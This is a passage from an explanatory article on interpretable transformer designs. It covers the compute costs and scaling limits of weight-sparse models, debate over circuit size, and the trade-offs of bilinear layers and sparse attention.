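Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect this gap to close. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion in the units better suited to scattered non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues also haven't been able to scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

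Circuit size is a separate problem. In a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, asked how the method would scale to circuits for things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large even if everything went well, and that capable models might do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

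One reply is that the sparse models are meant for study. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the paper's authors says that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of such models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, and then look for the same kinds of circuits in ordinary models.

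This depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. Their shared mistake on long lists is good evidence for that in one case. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting the same tokens, but this is weaker evidence, since some tokens would be hard to predict by any method. They also propose training a bridged sparse model only on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. That would take less work than explaining everything a model does, but the bridges have so far been tested only on very small models.

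Riggs instead replies that an interpretable model doesn't have to compete with the most capable ones. For a job such as driving a car, where mistakes can have serious consequences, a narrow model that engineers understand could be more useful than a more capable one that they don't. This argument works only if someone first explains a useful model well enough to guarantee its reliability.

Bilinear layers and sparse attention lose little performance and can be added to existing models, so they are much less open to the objection that interpretable transformers are impractical. But they have also made less of a model readable than more demanding methods have. OLMo-7B kept the same kind of MLP layer after it was trained to use sparse attention, and Pearce and colleagues still needed sparse autoencoders to find meaningful outputs in their bilinear language models.
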